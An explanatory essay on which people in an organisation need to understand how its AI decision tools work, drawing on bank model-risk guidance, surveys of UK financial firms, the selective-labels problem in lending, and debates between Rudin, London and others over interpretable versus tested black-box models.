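# Who in an organisation should understand how its AI decision tools work

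## Knowing how a tool works and checking how well it performs

An AI decision tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learned model to make or inform decisions about people or transactions. Banks use such tools to score loan applications, insurers to pick out claims to investigate, hospitals to help choose treatment, public agencies to assess benefit claims, and employers to shortlist candidates. Some tools make the decision without human review, while others give a score or recommendation to a member of staff, who then decides.

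A tool's internal logic is how it turns inputs into outputs, including what information it uses, how it weighs and combines that information, what its developers trained it to predict, and what assumptions they made. A competent analyst can check how well a tool performs without knowing any of this. Performance monitoring means repeatedly measuring a tool in use, for instance its error rate, its approval rate or shifts in its input data. Outcomes analysis compares a tool's outputs with what later happened, as when a lender compares forecast defaults with actual defaults. Both need only records of the tool's inputs, its outputs and what followed.

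Firms more often report checking how well their AI performs than fully understanding how it works. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms already using AI, 88% tracked accuracy or closely related measures. Of those using AI or planning to, only 34% said they had a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies in their operations, and 46% said "partial". These percentages are rough, because firms assessed themselves and could easily have meant different things by "complete".

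The regulators attributed the shortfall largely to models that firms had bought from other companies. An AI system's provider is the organisation that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own credit score is both. If it buys the score, the people who know the model best work for another company, which may have commercial reasons for keeping the details secret. In 2024 a third of the AI uses that firms reported to the Bank of England came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 100 firms completed it, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that these firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such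 systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances of safety.

A manager who hears that a tool has passed validation can't tell from that alone whether anyone examined how it works. Validation is a review of whether a tool is fit for its use, and a reviewer can examine the tool's design, its results or both. The current US banking guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other federal agencies, lists three components of validation. Outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring concern results. Conceptual soundness concerns design: the modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the way the developers built and tested the model. Where a review of the theory behind a model is impractical, however, the agencies accept other assessments of soundness, such as benchmarking against other models,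 which a reviewer can do by comparing outputs alone.

### What there is to know about a tool

"Understanding the tool" can mean at least three things: knowing its general rule, knowing why it gave a particular output, or knowing where it stops being reliable. Suppose a credit model's rule is to add points for income, subtract points for existing debt and missed payments, and recommend a loan above some cut-off. A particular applicant might have fallen short of the cut-off because of two missed payments last spring. And the model's scores for the self-employed might be little better than guesses because its developers had records only of salaried employees.

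People can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A loan officer who knows the reasons for one refusal may not know how the model will treat the next applicant. A tester who feeds in thousands of made-up applications may find where scores become erratic without learning the rule that produces them. Someone who can recite the formula may not know who was missing from the training data, because the formula does not contain that information. Knowing the model's limits may matter most in day-to-day use because, as the Federal Reserve and its sister agencies observe, even a sound model giving accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it.

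In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), which is mainly about scientific computing, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data used.

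Creel argues that each form can exist without the others, and her examples support this. Cosmologists had functional knowledge without structural knowledge of two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew the physics the packages were supposed to compute, but nobody noticed errors in the code until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project mapping distant galaxies, ran the same model through both and compared the outputs. The reverse can happen with a neural network. Given the weights and an input, an engineer can in principle trace every unit's response and predict the final classification, at least in a smaller network, and still be unable to say what rule the network has learned.

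Her example of a fault in the data is closer to ordinary decision tools. Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and these often count prior arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that skew. An expert could study the algorithm and code closely and still miss it, because finding it requires knowing how officials collected the data.

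A good account of one decision cannot substitute for knowledge of the whole model, even though an applicant's complaint usually concerns one decision. Creel points out that in a complicated program a few paths from input to output may be easy to follow, such as the path on which a bad input immediately produces an error message, while no one can follow the rest. A person who had traced only the easy path would have learned something true about the model without understanding it as a whole. The same caution applies to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method produces afterwards.

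Creel writes about opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, and leaves out secrecy and lack of training. A bank may face all three at once. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that "opacity" may refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people dealing with it. The people's situation is what matters when deciding who in an organisation should understand a tool. Even a simple ten-line scorecard is opaque to the bank that relies on it if no current employee has read it. Publishing the scorecard doesn't solve this problem. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the habit of assuming that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it.

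### Doing the work, answering for it and paying for it

Organisations tend to respond to worries about AI by naming somebody, but that person's role varies. Someone responsible for a task, in the everyday sense used in job descriptions, does it or sees that it is done. Someone accountable for it must give reasons for what was decided and, if things go wrong, act so that they go better next time. Liability means the adverse consequences that the law attaches to what a person or organisation did or failed to do. The intergovernmental OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes accountability and liability in much this way, but it uses "responsibility" more broadly, for a causal link between an actor and an outcome.

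At a lender, responsibility, accountability and liability may fall to different parties. An analyst is responsible for the monthly default report, the head of lending is accountable for the credit model, and the firm itself may be liable if the model leads it to break the law.

None of these positions guarantees knowledge of the tool's internal logic. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their AI framework, far more than the share claiming complete understanding. Most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. The OECD connects accountability with being able to explain the reasons for decisions, but "decision" could mean either the choice to adopt a tool or the result the tool gives in a particular case. The head of lending may be able to explain why she adopted the model, citing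 its test results and price, but not why it scored a particular applicant as it did.

### An invented lender

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a model to score 10,000 applicants and approves 6,000 of them. The model forecasts that 4% of the approved borrowers will default. A year later, 240 of them have defaulted, which is 4%.

However, 300 of the 4,000 people the lender refused had sufficient incomes and were refused only because they had left the income field blank, which the software read as zero. If they would have repaid at the same rate as the people the lender accepted, it turned away 288 good customers, who went without loans they could have afforded.

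Outcomes analysis shows nothing wrong, because the forecast and actual default rates are both 4%. The actual rate is 240 defaults divided by 6,000 approved applicants, which leaves out refused applicants because they had no loan to repay. The two rates would still match whether the lender had wrongly refused 300 people or 3,000. In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this general difficulty as the selective-labels problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) summarises the problem by saying that where outcomes exist only for the cases a rule accepts, an evaluation against those outcomes is biased. Employers face the same problem because they have no record of how rejected candidates would have performed in the job.

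In real lending, the unobserved part can be much larger than in the invented case. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records from the American lender LendingClub, and its 2012 sample contains 390,644 applications. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which defaulted. The other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, have no repayment outcome to observe.

Lenders and researchers deal with the missing outcomes of refused applicants in several ways, with varying success. A common one is to drop those applicants and judge the score on the rest. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this method by its trade name, the "known good-bad" approach. In the invented case, the fault would remain. Another method, reject inference, uses the behaviour of accepted applicants to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. This requires an assumption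 about how the two groups are related. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* also covers 2004 work by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumption held only under narrow conditions.

An engineer at the lender who knows how the software handles blanks can see the fault without waiting a year for any loan to mature, because she knows that the model treats a missing answer the same way as an income of zero. It matters which part of the internal logic she knows, because the algorithm itself may be sound. Income is a sensible thing to weigh, and the weight may be right. In Creel's terms, the fault lies in the code and in what happens when it runs on data that its programmers did not expect. A colleague who knew every weight in the model but not what happens to an empty field would have missed it.

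The lender could have found the problem without the engineer. It could have counted missing values in each field every month, or compared the refusal rate for applications with a blank income against the rate for complete ones, and the 300 would have stood out. It could also have submitted the same test application with and without an income. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), since superseded, already asked banks to verify that data inputs were complete. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Lenders can also learn something about the applicants they refuse. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed the credit reports of approved and refused applicants and used their record on other credit products to estimate the risk that the original lender never observed. More than 90% of the applicants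 in the sample had at least one loan product on file.

The example shows that outcomes analysis alone could not have found the fault. The reply is right that inside knowledge was not the only other way to find it, but wider monitoring still depends on somebody choosing what to count. If the fault dated from a redesign of the application form, the approval rate would have dropped from 63% to 60%, given a similar pool of applicants, and an alert analyst might have asked why. If the fault had been there since launch, the rate would have been 60% throughout, and the analyst would have had no change to notice. The analyst also has to know what the fields mean. In the LendingClub files that *Hidden Tails* uses, the loan amount for a rejected application is the amount the person asked for, but for an issued loan, the credit department may have reduced it. An analyst who compared the two columns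 without knowing this could find a difference between accepted and rejected applicants that comes partly from how the amounts were recorded.

### Four views

People who accept everything so far can still disagree about who should understand the tool and how much they need to know. One view is that someone inside the deploying organisation must know the tool's internal logic well enough to question it and get it changed. A second is that nobody who uses the tool needs to know how it reaches its results if those results hold up under wide and continuing tests. A third is that the knowledge should be divided among developers, reviewers, users and the provider, each holding the part their work requires. A fourth is that a named senior manager should answer for the tool and for making sure somebody understands it, whether or not that manager could explain the model personally.

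## The view that someone inside must know the internal logic

An organisation that cannot explain how its tool works will struggle to notice when staff misuse it, to repair it when it fails and to defend its results. Suppose a lender builds a model to score applicants for car loans, and a manager starts using it for loans to small businesses. The software accepts the new applications and still returns scores. A colleague who knows that the model relies heavily on the resale value of the car can tell on the first day that the scores are unreliable for business loans. Without her, the lender may not discover the problem until enough businesses have defaulted for the losses to show in its figures.

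Performance figures can show that a tool is failing without showing why. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ask banks to investigate forecasts that fall outside the expected range. A forecast may miss because the model omits something important, because it combines its factors wrongly, or by chance. The bank may need to add a variable, change the formula or leave the model alone, and it is hard to choose sensibly without knowing what the model already contains.

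Staff who weigh a score against their own knowledge also need to know what the score covers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. A judge who assumes the score includes it will not consider it at all. A loan officer can make the opposite mistake by marking an applicant down for debts already included in the score.

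A customer who asks why a lender refused her learns nothing about her own case from hearing that the model is right 95% of the time.

All this shows that somebody should know the logic, but that person could be a consultant. The two agencies let banks hire outside reviewers. They add that outsiders need time to learn a bank's data and systems, and they want a designated person at the bank who can understand and evaluate the outsiders' work. People who hold this view need only insist that someone on the staff know enough to find a serious flaw and get it fixed, not that every user understand the tool or that anyone trace each unit of a neural network.

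### The bulletin of 2000 and the guidance of 2011

US bank supervisors turned this view into detailed instructions. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin for national banks, was a forerunner. The OCC had seen several banks seriously harm their profits and reputations by relying on wrong price or exposure estimates, or by reading too much into a model's results. Many more had escaped large losses only by luck. *Model Validation* told banks to have an independent reviewer examine a model's logic, and to compare the model with others and its predictions with later events.

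One of its examples shows how tampering with a model's assumptions can produce outputs that falsely reassure managers. A modest change to the assumed volatility of interest rates can shrink a bank's estimated exposure to those rates or raise the estimated value of its derivatives. Senior managers will seldom notice the change, yet it can hide trading losses or a breach of the bank's risk limits. The OCC therefore wanted banks to record every model change and submit it for independent review.

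The OCC also rejected the idea that a bank need not check a purchased model's calculations because the model has "met the market test". Banks that applied good validation procedures to purchased models often found material errors.

The joint guidance replaced this bulletin (OCC, 2011) and extended it beyond validation to development, use and governance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third federal regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017 (OCC, 2026), and the three agencies replaced it in 2026. The 2011 guidance is still the fullest institutional statement of the view that a bank should understand how its models work internally. It covers far more than machine learning, since it defines a model as any quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Even an expert's judgement can be an input, as long as the output is a number.

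### What a validator does

Validation under the 2011 guidance has three core elements. One is evaluating conceptual soundness, for which a validator reads the developers' documentation and asks what evidence supports their methods and choice of variables. She also compares the design with alternative theories and checks whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. The agencies consider this last check especially important when the data come from outside the bank or the bank is launching a new product.

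She then tests the design with sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the output moves by a plausible amount. If £100 more in annual income halves an applicant's estimated risk, the model is probably unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unexpected interactions, and testing extreme values shows where the model breaks down. The agencies expect managers to plan what they will do with the results, which may mean altering the model, relying on it less, restricting its use or starting again.

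Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. The validator checks that data still arrive correctly, that the code does what it should and that nobody can change it without approval. She compares the model's outputs with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data or a rival model. A close match is evidence in the model's favour, but the agencies warn against relying on it too heavily. Two models trained on the same faulty records could match perfectly. She also studies overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's output aside. If overrides are frequent, or staff decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision.

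In outcomes analysis, the validator compares forecasts with what happened. The usual method is back-testing, which makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model and that is as long as the forecast period. A model that predicts default within two years therefore needs two years of results. Developers often set aside part of their original data to test a model, but the agencies do not accept this as a substitute for back-testing. While a bank waits for results, it can watch for early signs, such as missed first payments. It also needs more than one kind of test, because a model might rank borrowers in the right order and still put everyone's risk at half its true level.

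The agencies want this work to start before a bank first uses a model. If it reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. Once a model is in use, the bank should review it at least once a year. A model would not pass on good results alone, since conceptual soundness is a core element in its own right.

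### Effective challenge and who carries it out

The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) presents "effective challenge" as the guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives improve when the critics are separate from the developers, their pay rewards careful criticism and the bank's culture welcomes it. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

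A bank's model reviewers may have competence, the right incentives or influence without having all three. A brilliant analyst will go easy on a model if her bonus depends on its launch. The sales department may ignore a real flaw found by a well-paid, independent critic. For evidence of influence, the agencies suggest looking for a pattern of past cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. That is a better test than an organisation chart, although a bank with very good models would have fewer changes to show.

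The agencies value questions from the business managers who use a model, but don't rely on them. Users tend to question the parts that affect their own results or pay, and seldom dispute an output that helps them. They may also wrongly conclude that a model carries little risk because decisions based on it seem to turn out well for the bank. The hypothetical lender with the perfect default forecast could easily have made this mistake.

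The guidance spreads the work over several roles, and what each must know about the model varies a good deal.

| Role | Main duties | Knowledge that the guidance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | State the model's purpose, justify its theory and data, test it and document it | Detailed knowledge of the design, with its merits and limits |
| Model owner | Answer for the model's use and performance, make sure that it goes through validation and approval, and give validators the information they need | No stated level; the bank's policies set out the expertise |
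| Validator | Examine the design, the running of the model and its results, and raise problems with senior staff | Technical expertise, and familiarity with the business and the model's intended use |
| Control staff | Measure and limit risk, manage independent validation and restrict a model's use where necessary | No stated level; the bank's policies set out the expertise |
| Internal audit | Check that the other roles follow policy and that challenge really happens, without repeating the validators' work | Enough expertise in modelling concepts and their business use to judge the process |
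| Senior management | Set policies, assign competent staff, ensure effective challenge and act on findings | An understanding of model risk, including the limits of models used for decisions |
| Board | Approve policies, review them yearly and keep model risk within its tolerance | An understanding of model risk, for single models and in aggregate |

Under the guidance, the model owner has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance", but no role has equivalent accountability for understanding the model. Developers and validators need the knowledge to do their work, senior managers have to ensure that effective challenge takes place, and the bank's list of models should name the people responsible for developing and validating each one. But the guidance does not specify which role must be able to explain how a given model currently reaches its results.

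A defender of the guidance could argue that the owner must already make sure that developers build the model properly, which she can hardly do if nobody understands it. But she could do it with a signed validation report. This would show that a competent person once examined the model, perhaps a year ago, but she would still be unable to name anyone who could explain it now. The agencies may have deliberately avoided making one person accountable for understanding each model, since they wanted several people with different interests to examine it, and giving one person that responsibility might encourage the others to stop asking questions. Even so, the guidance does not identify the "someone" who, on this view, must know the internal logic.

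The documentation rule comes closest to testing whether the bank as a whole has the knowledge. Records should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The OCC's bulletin of 2000 described such records as a "corporate memory" for when key modellers leave, and reported that the most rigorous banks' policies required enough detail for someone to replicate the model precisely. A bank could test its records by giving them to a newcomer and asking how the model treats an empty income field. The agencies recognise that developers who know a model well may see little point in documenting it fully, and they advise banks to reward good documentation. Complete records make it possible for someone to understand the model, but the rule doesn't require anyone to read them.

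The view is harder to maintain for purchased models, where even the most developed rules in its favour call for less inside knowledge than they do for models a bank builds itself. The two agencies advise banks to have "as much knowledge in-house as possible", in case the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business. Banks should ask suppliers for evidence about design, data, tests and limitations, and then check the model against their own outcomes. But the agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code, and that a bank may then have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. A small bank may also manage without model developers on its staff, provided it chooses models and variables that suit its business.

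### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Banks could avoid much of this work by choosing models that people can follow. Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. She thinks interpretable models have no single definition, but they usually have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of points.

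Her objection to post-hoc explanations is partly logical. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. Any simpler explanation must therefore misdescribe the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

Even if an explanation's predictions always matched the model's, the two could still use different factors. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She also concludes that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either. That seems hasty, because a long record of accurate predictions could be a reason to trust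 a model that nobody can explain. Her argument is much stronger against relying on the explanation itself, as a clerk does when passing it on to a customer.

Rudin also points out that complicated tools make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, she calculates, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms for a model that needs three items.

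Interpretable models of this kind can come from machine learning. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the following sum:

share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

The value of λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Using records from Broward County in Florida, CORELS found the optimal list in under a minute. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward County data.

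A judge, a clerk and an auditor can all understand a model like that, so the organisation doesn't depend on one specialist. But reading the rules won't reveal everything that matters, such as a skew in the arrest records behind them, as in Creel's example.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

A lender might object that a model simple enough to read will make more mistakes, and that customers and shareholders will bear the losses. Some evidence from credit scoring supports this. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classification methods on several credit datasets in 2015 and found that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower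 who repaid. Guessing scores 50 points and perfect ranking scores 100. The ensembles would rank three to five more of every 100 such pairs correctly, which could matter a great deal to a large lender.

Rudin replies that such contests use fixed datasets, while real analysts go back and improve the data once they see what a model is doing. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led her team to correct the data and abandon false assumptions about how the records were created, which improved accuracy significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

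Rudin also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an interpretable model she built with colleagues won a prize. This is a useful counterweight to the 2015 results, although it covers only one dataset and comes from a participant.

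Her theoretical argument for expecting more such cases is based on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. A finite dataset often cannot distinguish between these models, so the set may be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. This conjecture about typical data gives people a reason to look for a simple model but does not guarantee that they will find one.

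More recent studies mostly support her on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as a list of loan applications. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 68,500 runs. Additive models are interpretable because they use a separate curve for each input and add up the values, so a person can inspect each curve.

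Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence on the other side in *TabArena*. They tested 16 methods on 51 datasets, hand-picked from more than 1,000. One method was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that also includes curves for some pairs of inputs. Two neural networks and two methods that combine many decision trees took the top four places ahead of it. The ranking uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%.

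However, Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much. A model that is ahead by a thousandth on every dataset will have a high rating but make almost no difference to a lender. Erickson and colleagues also used the datasets unchanged, and they acknowledge that improving the input variables could change the ranking. Rudin sees the same limitation in fixed-data contests.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models trained on a US health survey to identify which of 442,067 respondents had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. But two of the inputs were a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which patients often receive because of a heart attack. When the researchers removed these two, every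 model's AUC fell by about 0.05. The explainable boosting machine then had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best model. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best model took 19 minutes.

In this case, the choice of inputs mattered about fifty times as much as the choice between the readable model and the best one. Seeing that the two inputs inflated the results required knowing what they meant, and the readable models needed this inside knowledge just as much as the others did.

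Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that a single cut-off score detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. They could see in the explainable boosting machine that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking, which explains why deleting the terms for sex closed only part of the gap. They reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the curves and then adjusting the scores for each sex. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well and didn't require a readable model, since it also worked on one that nobody can read.

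The main drawback of interpretable models may be the extra work they require rather than lower accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with black boxes. For classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help to predict which method would perform best on it. An organisation may therefore have to try several. The methods that search for the sparsest model also took significantly longer to train. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more effort, and adds that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

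Restricting a model's form may also fail to make it easier for people to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The study also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes. The same review covers work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks in drug research. Ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and lists, but the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model was limited.

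Most of this evidence concerns data in tables and has little bearing on tools that read documents or scans. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples of a head or a wing, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. These networks are less transparent than a list of three rules, because a person can see which comparisons decided the result but not how the network learned to judge two pictures similar.

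Rudin proposes forbidding organisations to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal, also Rudin's, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal suits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies from task to task, and an organisation can measure it only by building both kinds of model. A ban would also require someone to decide when two models perform equally well, and a regulator who allowed a difference of 0.005 in AUC would reach different verdicts from one who allowed none.

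## The view that tested performance is enough

A rule in favour of readable tools leads to more mistakes whenever an opaque tool is more accurate. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a cancer that 200 of them have. A readable model finds 170 of the cancers, and an opaque model finds 180 with the same number of false alarms. If the hospital insists on the readable model, it misses ten more cancers. The hospital can learn which model is better by comparing their outputs with later diagnoses, without anyone needing to know how either model works.

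People who hold this view accept that somebody must design good tests and keep running them, but deny that the people who rely on a tool, or the organisation that deploys it, must also understand how it works internally.

### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. He begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer who recommends a bridge design can say what loads the bridge must carry and why a cheaper design would fail. Her explanation lets other people check her work, and it is useful because engineers understand nearly all the important factors that affect a bridge.

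Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still not certain why it works. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

London adds that plausible explanations have led doctors into serious mistakes. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers generally had a theory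 about why they should work.

Doctors' judgement can be opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often goes beyond the trial evidence. She may be unable to say what she relied on, or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy more easily than hers, so it would be odd to demand an explanation only from the model's developers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients benefit enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

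This argument is stronger the more accuracy a readable model would lose. On data in tables the loss is often tiny, as in the heart-attack comparison by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, so London's argument is a weaker reason for a lender to buy an opaque credit score than for a hospital to buy an opaque scan reader. His examples also support a narrower conclusion than he draws. The mastectomy case shows that a treatment needs testing even when there is an explanation of why it should work, but an explanation can still be useful after the treatment has passed its tests. Once pharmacologists learned that aspirin blocks the production of substances called prostaglandins, they could explain why it irritates the stomach as well as why it relieves pain.

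Accuracy tests are also weaker evidence than the trials London relies on. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on opaque medical models, describes his reasoning as a consistency argument, on which people should judge AI models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. In a randomised trial, researchers learn whether a drug helped by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who did not. A test on old records shows only that a model's predictions matched what happened. Doctors may ignore the predictions or respond to them badly, and patients may be no better off. To get comparable evidence, a lender would have to assign applications at random to the model or to its old method, and then compare the results.

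### Reliable results as grounds for belief

Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the time from a good watch knows what time it is, even if she doesn't know how the watch works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this theory to medical AI. They argue that a reliable algorithm gives doctors good reason to believe its results, and that greater transparency is not always necessary.

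Their version, computational reliabilism, draws on four kinds of evidence. Verification and validation check that the software calculates what it is meant to and that its results match what happens in the world. Robustness analysis tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions. The other two are the track record of similar methods, including their failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. A lender could gather all four for a credit score by checking the code, varying the inputs, looking up how such scores performed in past recessions and asking experienced credit analysts to review the design.

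Two of these four kinds of evidence require somebody to look inside the tool. A person who verifies the code has to know what it should do with a blank income field, and an expert who reviews the design has to understand it. Computational reliabilism therefore allows a loan officer to trust a score she can't explain, but it gives little support to an organisation that wants nobody, inside or outside, to examine the model.

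*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments about explainable AI in clinics, includes a similar view. It holds that clinicians need some transparency about a tool, but if they are satisfied that it is accurate and reliable, they do not need an in-depth explanation of each recommendation. Clinicians have good grounds for being satisfied if they have read a careful test on patients like their own, but not if they have only heard a sales presentation.

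A good reason to believe an output may not be enough reason to act on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) emphasise this difference between epistemic justification, which concerns what to believe, and normative justification, which concerns what to do. Durán and Jongsma accept that ethical concerns remain after a doctor has reason to trust a result. Suppose a model reliably ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive, and a singer would give up some months of life to keep her voice. Her doctor needs to know that the developers trained the model to predict only survival. That is a fact about the model's internal logic, though a single line on the screen could supply it.

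In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say their commentators' most prominent worry was about the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. The disagreement is smaller if people treat the two as complements. A doctor can learn from test results how often the tool is right, and from a short account of what it predicts whether it answers her patient's question.

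### Doubts about current explanations

The case for relying on tests is stronger if the available explanations are poor. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned against relying on current explanation methods when making decisions about individual patients. One common method colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a model's output. If the model reports pneumonia and the method highlights a patch of lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to a sign of infection or to something irrelevant in the same place. She may assume that it responded to what she would have looked for, and trust it more than she should.

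Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam cautioned against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They recommended rigorous validation instead, including tests on data from outside the setting where the model was developed. Rudin shares their distrust of post-hoc explanations but recommends using a model that needs none. The choice between these recommendations depends largely on whether a readable model of similar accuracy exists for the task.

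*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A hospital could test the claim about accuracy by giving explanations to half of its doctors and comparing the two groups' errors. It should look especially closely at cases where the model is wrong, because a persuasive explanation does the most damage there.

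### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug trial supports using the drug on people like those who took part. London acknowledges that doctors already go beyond this evidence when they treat patients who are older or sicker than the participants. But human bodies respond to aspirin today much as they did fifty years ago, while a lender's applicants can change within months, for example if a recession begins or an advertising campaign attracts younger customers. Unlike patients' bodies, applicants may also learn which answers raise their scores and change what they write.

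A model's inputs can change even when the applicants stay the same, for example if a supplier of credit data starts recording closed accounts differently. This is like a factory changing the dose in a tablet without changing the label. Drug manufacturers have strict controls to prevent that, but many software users have no comparable controls on their data.

The model itself may also change. Developers can retrain a model every month and keep the same name, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule that researchers tested. *Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on diabetes apps, describes a US Food and Drug Administration framework that lets makers of AI-driven medical products keep refining them, subject to safeguards that begin before they reach the market. As these changes accumulate, the original test results come to describe a version that nobody uses any more.

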